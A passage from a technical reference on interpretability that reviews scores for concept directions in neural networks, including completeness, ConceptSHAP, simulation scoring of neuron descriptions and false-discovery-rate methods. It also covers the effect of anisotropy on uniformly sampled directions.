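3. Feed the reconstructed feature vectors through the remaining layers h of the original network, which stay unchanged, and measure the accuracy.

If v_c(x) stands for the concept scores of input x, f for the full network and a_r for the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness of the set is

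$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v_c(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

The symbol "sup" refers to the best possible g. Training only approximates it, so a low result can also mean that g was too small or poorly trained.

One network classified film reviews as positive or negative with an accuracy of 0.9. Four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for this network, which means that the concept scores alone allowed an accuracy of about 0.89, if guessing gives 0.5.

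To divide the credit among the concepts, Yeh and colleagues used the Shapley value from game theory and called the result ConceptSHAP. The share of concept i in a set C_S of m concepts is

$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C_S \setminus \{i\}} \frac{(m-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{m!}\,\big[\eta(S\cup\{i\}) - \eta(S)\big]$$

Concept i's score is the average rise in completeness when it joins, taken over all possible orders of adding the concepts one at a time. In the game with two coins, the first coin to join adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each coin scores 0.5.

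The film reviews are a good example of how this differs from a push. The first concept covered direct criticism, with words such as "worst" and "awful", and the second covered weaker negative words such as "not" and "even". When Yeh and colleagues appended five typical phrases for the first concept to every test review, the average prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases for the second lowered it only to 0.364. Yet the second had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with mildly negative reviews that the first concept doesn't explain well. (The four published values add up to 0.90, although by definition they should add up to the completeness score of 0.97.)

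A concept can also carry information about the output without influencing it. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) works out the simplest case, in which a concept c and a prediction h each take only the values 1 and −1. The accuracy term in the completeness score then becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell = 1,-1} \big|E[h(x) \mid c(x)=\ell]\big| \cdot \Pr(c(x)=\ell)$$

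Suppose half the inputs have the concept, and the prediction is positive for 80% of these and for 30% of the rest. The expected values are 0.6 and −0.4, and the formula gives 0.75. This is the accuracy of guessing that the prediction is positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent. The result would be the same whether the network used the concept or only something correlated with it.

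Completeness is most informative when the set of directions is small. In the version without the threshold, given in the 2022 review by Yeh and colleagues, any d linearly independent directions are fully complete, because the d inner products determine the feature vector exactly. (This is elementary algebra and does not come from the review.) If a set is very complete but makes no sense to people, it may simply contain enough directions to reconstruct most of the feature vector. The network may also rely on concepts that are hard to explain, as their 2019 paper suggests.

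### Do the top images look alike?

If a direction stands for something visible, the images furthest along it should have something in common. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, turned this idea into an interpretability index. For a direction v, they take the M = 5 images from a data set with the highest activation along v and compare them in pairs:

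$$II(v) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\mathrm{sim}(x_j,x_k)$$

They call this an average over pairs, which would mean dividing by M², but the difference affects only the scale. Their main similarity measure, LPIPS, compares the features that a separate image network extracts from the two pictures.

Klindt and colleagues checked LPIPS against an earlier $12,000 experiment with people. Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two further images would also activate it strongly. The automated version picks whichever image is closest by LPIPS to one of the nine strong ones. It agreed reasonably well with people in the early layers of the network, with an area under the curve (AUC) of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was worse in later layers, so Klindt and colleagues ran their remaining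 tests on image networks in an early layer.

Directions found by clustering the feature vectors with k-means had a higher average index than individual neurons and directions from several other methods, including a sparse autoencoder (−0.0159 against −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, in arbitrary units). Varying the number of clusters between 128 and 512 made no difference. Clusters also scored higher than neurons in untrained networks, so their higher score alone does not show that training created the concepts.

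The index probably favours k-means to some extent, because images with similar feature vectors in an early layer often look alike. When Klindt and colleagues tried other similarity measures, k-means had the largest advantage over neurons for average colour and a smaller one for more abstract kinds of similarity.

A concept such as "toy" would score badly on the index because toys vary so much in appearance, while five near-identical photographs would score very well. Five images also reveal little about the rest of a direction's range. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) cites evidence that explanations based only on the highest activations are fragile and easy to manipulate. Klindt and colleagues did test less extreme activations with the automated choice task. Accuracy fell for both clusters and neurons but remained higher for clusters.

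### Descriptions written by a language model

For text, a language model can write a description of a direction, and another can test it. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, developed the procedure for single neurons, and others later applied it to the latents of sparse autoencoders. GPT-4 first received passages along with the neuron's activation at each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. It then received only the description and some passages, and predicted the activation at each token. The score of a description E is the correlation between predicted and true activations, which *NeuronScope* (2026), a more recent system for the same task, writes as

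$$\mathrm{Score}(E) = \mathrm{Corr}(\hat a(E),\, a)$$

Researchers call this simulation scoring. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the real activations. According to OpenAI's announcement, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 had a description scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

Even a high score can be misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8 on new sentences. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated the neuron (precision), and only 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron fitted the description (recall). Within this group, higher simulation scores did not correspond to better results.

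An inaccurate description can score well because of how the test passages are chosen. Huang and colleagues note that each score rested on ten passages, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five drawn at random. They imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If 1% of passages contain "2001", there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five random passages does, so the test usually misses the error.

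In a second test, Huang and colleagues checked whether the model used the neurons as described. For a neuron supposedly about years, for example, they could ask the model which year comes after a given one, and swap in the neuron's activation from a prompt with a different year. If the model used the neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match. They found little or no effect, even for the best descriptions.

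Descriptions can also be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every case but also many in which the latent is inactive, while "stop after don't" is always right but misses the cases after "won't". According to EleutherAI, simulation scoring tends to favour descriptions that are too broad.

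In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) propose two tests that are cheaper than simulation and include many passages in which the latent is inactive. In *detection*, a language model uses the description to predict which passages activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the latent. The researchers estimate that scoring 100,000 latents costs about $600 to $700 with either test and $3,600 or more with simulation, using the same 70-billion-parameter model for all three. Across 81 descriptions, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

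These tests still favour latents that are easy to describe, such as one that responds to a single word. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that latents from networks with random weights often scored about as well as those from trained networks, though the latents from random networks tended to respond to fewer distinct tokens.

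All of the tests so far describe a latent by the text that activates it, which may be harder than describing it by its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs, so they added an intervention score. The model writes text with and without a push along the latent's direction, and a second language model assigns a log-probability to the description after reading each text. The score is the average increase in that log-probability from the ordinary text to the pushed text. A strong enough push can make almost any latent look clear by forcing the same output every time, so they compare pushes with the same average KL divergence. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so a search that used only fuzzing would miss some directions with a clear effect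 on the output.

### The scores side by side

| Score | What it measures | A direction scores well if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | Influence on the model | small steps raise the class probability for most inputs | many ties; misses effects that change sign |
| Mean sensitivity | Influence on the model | small steps raise the class probability strongly on average | opposite effects cancel |
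| Standard deviation of sensitivities | Influence on the model | its effect varies from input to input | zero for a strong but constant effect |
| KL divergence after a push | Influence on the model | a push changes the output probabilities | depends on the length of the push |
| Completeness (for a set) | Information about the output | the concept scores are enough to recover the model's accuracy | concepts can be informative without having any influence; large sets score well |
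| Interpretability index | Intelligibility to people | its top images look alike | covers five images; misses abstract concepts |
| Simulation, detection and fuzzing | Intelligibility to people | a short description predicts where it is active | favours simple patterns; ignores effects on the output |
| Intervention score | Both | a push has an effect that a short description captures | only comparable between pushes of equal strength |

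## How are false discoveries controlled when hundreds of directions are tested?

Testing 500 meaningless directions at the 5% level produces about 25 false discoveries on average. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides that level by the number of tests, so each direction must pass at a level of 0.0001. This limits the chance of even one false discovery to at most 5%, but it also misses many real effects.

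Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that guarding against even one false discovery is often stricter than necessary. Someone who screens chemicals for possible drugs can accept a few false leads, as long as they don't overwhelm the confirmatory work that follows. Janik and Sankaran can also accept a few, and they adopted the false discovery rate.

### P-values from random directions

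A p-value is the probability that a meaningless direction would score at least as high as the candidate did. Janik and Sankaran propose to estimate it by drawing J′ reference directions uniformly from the sphere and counting how many match or beat the candidate:

$$p_j = \frac{\#\{\mathrm{TCAV}(v^*) \ge \mathrm{TCAV}(v_j)\}}{J'}$$

Here v* is a reference direction. If 12 of 500 reference directions score at least as high as the candidate, the candidate's p-value is 0.024. This is a randomisation test. The test is one-sided, so only high scores count as unusual. A candidate with a TCAV score of 0.02 therefore gets a p-value near 1, although the opposite direction would score about 0.98. A two-sided version would compare the scores' distances from 0.5.

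Janik and Sankaran's formula counts ties, so a direction whose sensitivities are all positive can get a p-value above zero, although they write that it must be zero. Such a direction scores 1, and every reference direction that also scores 1 adds to its p-value. In the earlier example with three gradients, over a third of all directions score 1, so each of them would get a p-value of about 0.35. Their claim would hold if the formula counted only strictly higher scores. Counting ties makes the test too cautious, because if many reference directions score 1, no candidate can pass, even one that also scores 1.

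### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Suppose a screen accepts R candidates, V of them wrongly. The *false discovery rate* is the expected value of V/R, where V/R counts as zero if the screen accepts nothing. To keep this rate below a level α, the screen sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the ith one with αi/m. It then accepts every candidate up to and including the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

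Benjamini and Hochberg's own example is a trial of two treatments for heart attacks, with 15 comparisons of deaths, bleeding and other events. These are the nine smallest p-values, with the thresholds for α = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 |
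| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 |

The other six p-values are all above 0.3. The procedure accepts the first four comparisons, including the difference in deaths (p = 0.0095). Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.0033 for each comparison and accepts three, while testing each comparison separately at 0.05 would accept all nine.

The procedure keeps the proportion of false discoveries below α on average over many repetitions. Janik and Sankaran describe it as a guarantee that the proportion stays below α, but Benjamini and Hochberg explain that no method can guarantee this for a single screen, because if every candidate is meaningless, accepting just one makes the proportion 100%. In that case, the procedure limits the chance of accepting any candidate. At α = 0.05, a screen of 500 meaningless candidates should produce no discoveries at least 95%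 of the time.

This relies on valid p-values, and a small flaw in the formula above can spoil them. A candidate that beats all its reference directions gets a p-value of exactly zero, which the procedure always accepts. With 500 reference directions and no ties, a meaningless candidate comes top by luck once in 501 tries. If each of 500 candidates has its own reference set, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. (The calculation is not in the paper.)

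Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a standard formula that avoids the problem by adding one to both the count and the total:

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \#\{\mathrm{TCAV}(v^*) \ge \mathrm{TCAV}(v_j)\}}{J' + 1}$$

The smallest possible p-value is now 1/501, or about 0.002. With 500 candidates and α = 0.05, the procedure can accept candidates with that p-value only if at least 20 of them reach it. To accept a single candidate on its own, it would need at least 9,999 reference directions.

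### Can all candidates share one reference set?

Janik and Sankaran thought that every candidate needed fresh reference directions, because the original proof assumes independent tests. Testing 500 candidates with 500 reference directions each would take 250,000 draws, which they gave as a reason to prefer another method.

Bates and colleagues, whose results were published while the paper was awaiting online release, show that this drawback is avoidable. They study outlier detection, in which many new data points are compared with one set of ordinary points. The resulting p-values are not independent, because an unusual reference set shifts them all up or all down. But the dependence is positive and weak (the correlation between any two ordinary points' p-values is 1/(n + 2) for n reference points), and Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false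 discovery rate. Their proof also applies to directions because, once the network and images are fixed, the scores of uniformly drawn directions are independent draws from one distribution. The basic version assumes that no scores tie, but an adjusted version allows ties.

Other procedures can produce too many false alarms. Fisher's combination test, for example, combines all the p-values into a single test of whether anything unusual is present. With three times as many test points as reference points, its false alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

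Sharing a reference set also weakens the guarantee, which now holds only on average over possible reference sets. With only 100 reference points, a threshold meant to pass 10% of ordinary points has a real chance of passing more than 15%. With 1,600, it is very unlikely to pass more than 12%. This variation matters for a company with one expensive set of clean data. But reference directions are easy to generate, so a researcher can draw several thousand.

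### Why the test should find nothing

A more basic problem is that Janik and Sankaran draw the candidates and the reference directions from the same uniform distribution. Ties aside, each candidate is therefore equally likely to take any rank among its 500 reference directions, so its p-value is uniformly distributed no matter what the network has learned. This argument is this report's own and doesn't come from any of the papers.

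*ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, states that p-values of this kind are valid under *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the items would not change their joint distribution. An outlier test works because outliers violate this condition, while ordinary points satisfy it. In the screen, all 500 candidates satisfy it because they come from the same distribution as the reference directions, which is the null hypothesis.

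The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure should therefore usually report no discoveries, even if the network has a clean direction for stripes. Suppose that 2% of all directions matter greatly to the zebra class and outscore the rest. About 10 of the 500 candidates will be among them, and so will about 10 of 500 reference directions. The best candidates' p-values will be roughly 1/500, 2/500, 3/500 and so on, which are about 20 times the procedure's thresholds at α = 0.05.

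TCAV's test avoids this because the stripes direction comes from pictures of stripes and the reference directions come from random pictures. Janik and Sankaran drew both from a uniform distribution, which removed the contrast. The p-values are still useful as percentiles. A researcher with time to examine ten candidates should probably start with the ten that have the smallest p-values, but there is no guarantee about how many of them are false discoveries.

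### Local false discovery rates

In their experiment, Janik and Sankaran used local false discovery rates, which need no reference directions. The method is best known from work by the statistician Bradley Efron. Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, assumes that each case is either null, with probability p₀, or non-null, with probability p₁ = 1 − p₀. Null scores have density f₀ and non-null scores have density f₁, so the scores as a whole have the density f = p₀f₀ + p₁f₁. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a case with score z is null:

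$$\mathrm{fdr}(z) = \frac{p_0 f_0(z)}{f(z)}$$

One of Efron's examples compares 6,033 genes in men with and without prostate cancer. About 2.7 null genes should score between 3.1 and 3.3, but 17 genes did. The ratio is 0.16, so about one in six of these genes is probably null. Efron reports cases with a local false discovery rate of at most 0.2.

The denominator f can be estimated from the scores themselves. The difficulty is f₀. Textbook theory often says that null scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but real data can look quite different. Efron's *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* (2004) therefore fits an *empirical null*, a normal curve centred on the peak of f, with a width set by the curvature of log f at that point:

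$$\delta_0 = \arg\max_z f(z), \qquad \sigma_0 = \left[-\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\log f(z)\right]^{-1/2}_{z=\delta_0}$$

Here δ₀ is the mean of the curve and σ₀ its standard deviation. The fit makes sense if most scores near the peak come from null cases, and Efron assumes that at least 90% of all cases are null. Some such assumption is necessary because moving part of f₁ into f₀ can give exactly the same mixture.

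Choosing an empirical null instead of the theoretical one can greatly change the number of discoveries. In a breast cancer study, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 107 genes with the theoretical null and none with the empirical null. In an HIV study, switching from the theoretical to the empirical null raised the number from 22 to 180.

There is no standard theoretical distribution for the standard deviation of a random direction's sensitivities, so Janik and Sankaran had to estimate the null distribution from their scores. But their candidates all come from one distribution, without a separate group of null directions. The method detects a difference between the actual distribution of the scores and the fitted curve.

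An idealised case, calculated for this reference work, shows how this can happen. The layer has thousands of dimensions, but a class's sensitivities vary equally along two perpendicular directions and no others. The scores of uniformly drawn candidates then closely follow a Rayleigh distribution, which has a longer right tail than a normal curve. If its peak is at s, Efron's formulas give an empirical null with mean s and standard deviation 0.71s. The local false discovery rate, calculated as f₀/f, drops below 0.2 for scores above about 3.3s. Roughly 0.4% of candidates score that high, so a screen of 500 would flag about two.

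Those two candidates do lie unusually close to the plane that matters, so the ranking is sensible. But they are simply the top of a continuous range, and the cut-off depends on the shape of the tail. In a layer with only 20 dimensions, the tail is shorter and the same calculation flags none, even though two directions still account for all the variation. (Janik and Sankaran's screen did flag directions in 20 dimensions, where the effects along the two directions need not be equal.)

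Their choice is defensible because almost every random direction has some small effect on the output, so a strict null hypothesis of no effect would be false for nearly all of them. A screen that picks out effects much stronger than the bulk may be more useful. Efron prefers the word "interesting" to "significant" because a small effect can be real and still not worth a researcher's time. The screen's local false discovery rate should then be read as a measure of how unusual a direction is. Janik and Sankaran's claim that it guarantees control of the false discovery rate holds only if the two-group model is right.

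### Better reference distributions

A useful reference distribution differs from the candidates in the property the researcher wants to test. To test whether a direction matters especially for zebras, the researcher could compute the sensitivity of the zebra probability to that direction for images of every class, shuffle the class labels, and recalculate the direction's score for the images now labeled "zebra". Repeating the shuffle and recalculation many times gives the scores to expect if class membership made no difference. This tests whether the direction's effect is specific to zebras rather than whether it has any effect, because a direction that raises the zebra probability equally for every image would not stand out.

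Efron notes that shuffling labels can't detect correlations between samples. In the breast cancer data, shuffled labels gave almost the theoretical null, although the actual scores were much more spread out. Efron found that samples in these data were correlated, though they were supposed to be independent. Several frames from one zebra video could cause the same problem in an image collection.

Another option is to repeat the screen in a network with random weights, which tests whether the results depend on training. A direction in the trained network has no counterpart in the random one, so the test has to compare whole distributions of scores. The scores may also need rescaling, since the two networks' gradients can differ greatly in size.

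Candidates could instead come from data or from a search, with random directions as the reference. The two distributions then differ, so the test can reject the null hypothesis. But if feature vectors vary far more along some directions than others, candidates taken from the data could outscore uniformly random ones without representing a concept. Reference directions with the same overall spread as the data would be fairer. If the candidates were optimised for a high score, the reference directions should go through the same optimisation, for instance with shuffled labels.

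Researchers can also rescore the best candidates on images that weren't used to choose them. This leaves fewer tests to correct for, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 for ten finalists instead of 0.0001 for 500 candidates. New images protect against a lucky choice of images, but not against mistaking an ordinary random direction for a special one. In the example with three gradients, about 70% of all directions score exactly 0 or 1, and they would score the same on new images with similar gradients. Rescoring therefore works best when combined with one of the other comparisons.

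### Betting against a concept

Researchers have since applied formal error control to concept-based methods, though mostly for concepts that a user supplies. In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) measure how much of a concept is in an image by taking the inner product of the image's feature vector and the concept's vector. Their simplest null hypothesis is that this amount is statistically independent of the model's prediction.

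They test it with a betting game. The bettor looks at two images at a time, each with a prediction and a concept amount, and compares these real pairs with pairs made by swapping the two amounts. If prediction and concept are independent, swapping makes no difference and no strategy can win on average. If they are related, the bettor can learn from earlier images how real pairs look and make money. The bettor's wealth starts at K₀ = 1 and changes with every bet:

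$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t)$$

Here v_t is the fraction of the wealth that the bettor stakes and κ_t is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, so at α = 0.05 the test rejects once the wealth reaches 20 times its starting value. The wealth tends to reach this threshold sooner when the relationship is strong, so the concepts can also be ranked by how soon their tests reject.

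To control the false discovery rate among m concepts, Teneggi and Sulam require wealth to reach m/α for the first accepted concept, m/(2α) for the second, and so on. With 20 concepts and α = 0.05, the first two thresholds are 400 and 200. The guarantee holds regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

The mathematics doesn't require the concepts to have names, so the game could also test 500 random directions, with a first threshold of 10,000. The results would probably be disappointing, because with enough images the test would reject independence for nearly every direction. The prediction and the position along a direction both come from the same feature vector, so they will rarely be exactly independent. This is an inference from the method, not a finding of the paper.

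Teneggi and Sulam also have a stricter test of whether a concept is still informative once all the other concepts are known. This works for the roughly 20 concepts they intend to test. But with 500 random directions in a 20-dimensional layer, the projections onto any 20 of them would normally determine the whole feature vector, so no direction could add information beyond the other 499.

### Knockoffs for sparse autoencoders

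*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses *knockoffs* to test latents that a sparse autoencoder has already learned. Knockoffs are artificial copies of variables that have the same correlations as the originals but no connection of their own to the outcome. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites another paper that used knockoffs for concept-based explanations of image classifiers.

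Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 latents from the small language model Pythia-70M and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. A logistic regression then predicted whether each sentence was positive or negative from the latents and their knockoffs together. The statistic for latent j is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's coefficient:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

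For an irrelevant latent, W_j is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative values gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method selected the 129 latents with W_j of at least 0.158. The selection rule implies that at most 11 latents had W_j of −0.158 or below.

This avoids the problem with uniform directions, because a relevant latent and its knockoff differ in their relation to the outcome. But the guarantee requires knockoffs with the right distribution, and Enkhbayar generated them as if the latents were normally distributed. The latent with the third-highest statistic was active on only 5% of the sentences, so a normal distribution describes it poorly. The outcome was also the sentences' true sentiment rather than anything Pythia produced, so a selected latent carries information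 about sentiment that the model may not use.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. The fact that they weren't selected doesn't show this, because a test can easily miss real effects. In the prostate cancer study, Efron estimated that about 422 genes were non-null, but only 51 had a local false discovery rate low enough to report.

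## Why does uniform sampling miss dense regions of the feature distribution?

Janik and Sankaran acknowledge that uniform sampling draws too few of the directions in which many feature vectors lie. This affects their method twice, because they sample both the candidates and the reference directions uniformly. They found uniform sampling sufficient in preliminary experiments, but suggested that future work give more weight to directions with more observations. They didn't estimate how serious the problem is, so the calculations below are this reference's own unless a source is named.

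### Where feature vectors point and how they vary

A "dense" direction can mean one that the feature vectors point along or one that they vary along. Suppose that d = 2, half the feature vectors are (10, 1) and the other half are (10, −1). They all point almost exactly along (1, 0), but they differ only along (0, 1).

Each meaning has its own measure. The *cosine* of two vectors is their inner product after scaling both to length one, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average cosine of random pairs is close to 0 if feature vectors point evenly in all directions, and close to 1 if they form a narrow cone. To measure variation, researchers can run a PCA and count the components needed to cover most of the variance.

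Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report both measures for 21 language models, using the same sentences in ten languages. These are four of the models:

| Model | Mean cosine | Components for 98% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.86 | 20 |
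| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |

The vectors in OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B lie in equally narrow cones. In OPT-6.7B they vary along thousands of directions, but in Qwen3-8B nearly all the variation lies in a plane.

How feature vectors vary is usually more relevant to finding concepts than where they point. A direction for stripes has to separate images with stripes from images without, and a component that all feature vectors share can't do this. Janik and Sankaran's suggestion, taken literally, is about where the vectors point. Following it in the two-dimensional example without first subtracting the mean would put nearly all the candidates close to (1, 0), which doesn't distinguish any of the inputs.

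### Nearly perpendicular to everything

Let v be a uniformly drawn direction and u any fixed one, such as a true stripes direction. The sphere looks the same from every side, so u can be taken as the first axis, and the cosine is then the first component of v. The squares of the d components add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, which must be 1/d. The cosine has mean zero, so its variance is also 1/d. The chance that it exceeds a value t is

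$$P(u \cdot v > t) = \frac{\int_t^1 (1-x^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,dx}{\int_{-1}^1 (1-x^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,dx}$$

This table applies the formula to the 20-unit simulation, to a layer with 768 activations (the size used in the smallest GPT-2) and to the GoogleNet layer:

| d | Standard deviation of the cosine | Chance of a cosine above 0.5 | Typical best of 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.22 | about 1% | 0.6 |
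| 768 | 0.036 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.11 |
| 190,608 | 0.0023 | practically zero | 0.007 |

In the simulation, about 5 of the 500 candidates should have a cosine above 0.5 with any given direction. A cosine of 0.5 is still a loose match, at an angle of 60 degrees. At d = 768, the candidate closest to the stripes direction would typically have only about 1% of its squared length along that direction. The images furthest along this candidate would mostly rank highly for reasons other than stripes, so a person looking at them would be unlikely to think of stripes.

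The simulation was therefore an easy test. It had few dimensions, and a candidate only had to lean towards the plane that mattered.

A uniform draw is as unlikely to land near a direction where many feature vectors lie as near one where none do. In a large layer, 500 uniform draws will miss any given direction, whether common or rare, so density does not cause these misses.

### Layers without negative activations

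Because ReLU outputs are never negative, all feature vectors in the simulation lie in the *positive orthant*, the part of the space where no coordinate is below zero. Each component of a uniform direction is positive with probability 1/2, independently of the other signs, so the chance that all 20 are positive is

$$2^{-20} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}050{,}000}$$

The chance that at least one of 500 candidates points into the orthant is about 1 in 2,100, so almost certainly none of the candidates in the simulation pointed to where the feature vectors were. Even the candidate with the most positive components would typically have only 16 or 17.

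Yet the screen flagged sensible directions. It could do so because a concept direction is a change between feature vectors, which usually lowers some activations. For example, the change from (3, 0) to (1, 2) is (−2, 2), which is outside the orthant although both endpoints are inside. The direction that TCAV obtains from a linear classifier can have negative components for the same reason. So the orthant argument is correct, but it is little help in estimating how many concepts a screen misses.

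ReLU also affects cosine similarity, the usual measure of density. It replaces every negative number in a vector with zero. For two long vectors of independent standard normal numbers, the resulting components have a mean of 1/√(2π) and a mean square of 1/2, so the cosine of the two vectors is close to (1/(2π))/(1/2) = 1/π, or 0.32. The vectors therefore seem to lie in a cone, although they still vary equally along every direction.

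### Sparse directions

Reinbold and Westermann (2020) encountered the limits of uniform sampling in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*. Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or combination of units. Reinbold and Westermann wanted to reverse this and recover the combination from the image. To test their method, they needed sample combinations, expressed as unit vectors with one component per channel (512 in one GoogleNet layer).

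They began with uniform sampling but abandoned it because the vectors weren't representative. People who use feature visualisation are mostly interested in *sparse* combinations, which have only a few large components, and especially in single channels. They measured sparseness with a formula by Hoyer that compares the sum of the absolute components with the vector's length. For n components it is

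$$\mathrm{sparseness}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Sparseness ranges from 0 for a vector with equal components to 1 for a single channel. Reinbold and Westermann sampled 10,000 vectors uniformly in each of 2, 10 and 100 dimensions and found that sparse ones quickly become rare as the dimension rises. This happens because the absolute components of a uniformly sampled vector sum to about 0.8√n when the number of components, n, is large. With 100 components, the sparseness is therefore about 0.22 and nearly always between 0.15 and 0.3.

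Instead of using uniform samples directly, the researchers chose a sparseness between 0 and 1 at random and adjusted a uniform vector until it had that sparseness. In an early version of the method, one step fitted a subspace to the sample vectors. With uniform samples, this step often found a slightly inferior solution that failed for single channels. This happened much less often with the new samples.

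Single channels may not be the best concept directions, but a method can work on uniformly sampled directions and still fail on the ones people want to study.

### Variance along a uniform direction

As with the gradients earlier, the expected variance along a uniform direction v is the average eigenvalue, this time of the covariance matrix Σ of the feature vectors:

$$E[v^\top \Sigma v] = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{d}$$

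The trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the eigenvalues.

Suppose d = 20 and the total variance is 20, with 10 along one axis and the rest spread evenly over the other 19, or about 0.53 each. A direction drawn uniformly at random has an expected variance of 1, a tenth of the maximum, and half of all draws have less than 0.76. The highest variance among 500 draws would typically be about 4.5. With d = 768 and half the variance still along one axis, the expected variance is 1/384 of the maximum.

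At the GoogleNet layer, the first principal component explains 2% of the variance, which is about 3,800 times the average for each of the 190,608 dimensions. Part of this is an artefact of fitting the PCA to only 600 images. With that many images, the first component would explain about 0.2% of the variance even if it were spread equally across all dimensions. The measured share is ten times that, so this layer is anisotropic too.

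Directions with low variance can still be important. Holmström and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify which of ten languages a sentence was in from its feature vector. In several layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3-3B and BLOOM-7.1B, classifiers that used only the components holding 98% of the variance performed at chance level, while those that used only the directions holding the remaining 2% were 96 to 99% accurate. Someone who searched only the high-variance directions in these layers would conclude that the layers no longer encoded the language.

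### A common concept and a rare one

Suppose the feature vectors form two clusters, each covering 1% of all directions. The first contains 95% of the data and the second contains 5%. Of 500 uniformly sampled candidates, about five fall in each cluster. With 10,000 feature vectors, the denser cluster gets about one candidate for every 1,900 vectors and the sparser one gets about one for every 100, so the denser cluster gets 19 times fewer candidates per vector.

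Five candidates are too few for the large cluster if it covers dozens of concepts, such as different breeds of dog, but more than enough if it consists of thousands of nearly identical patches of blue sky. The number of feature vectors in a region doesn't show how many concepts there are to find. In a large layer, 500 draws would miss both clusters anyway, because clusters of any reasonable width cover only a tiny share of the sphere.

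### How anisotropic are real networks?

Evidence of anisotropy in language models goes back to fixed word vectors. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Mu and Viswanath reported in 2018 that these vectors share a large mean and a few dominant components, which reflect a word's frequency more than its meaning. Subtracting the mean and removing those components improved performance on downstream tasks.

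Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, in which a word's vector depends on the sentence around it. In almost every layer of the three models, the vectors lay in a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the average cosine between the vectors of random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. If the directions were uniformly distributed in 768 dimensions, the average cosine would be 0, and 95% of pairs would have a cosine below 0.06.

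Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) extended the measurements to speech and image models in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. Every layer of the speech transformers they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Image models varied more. The cosine was low in every layer of the vision transformer ViT, and close to zero in another, MiT, and in most convolutional networks, an older family that includes GoogleNet.

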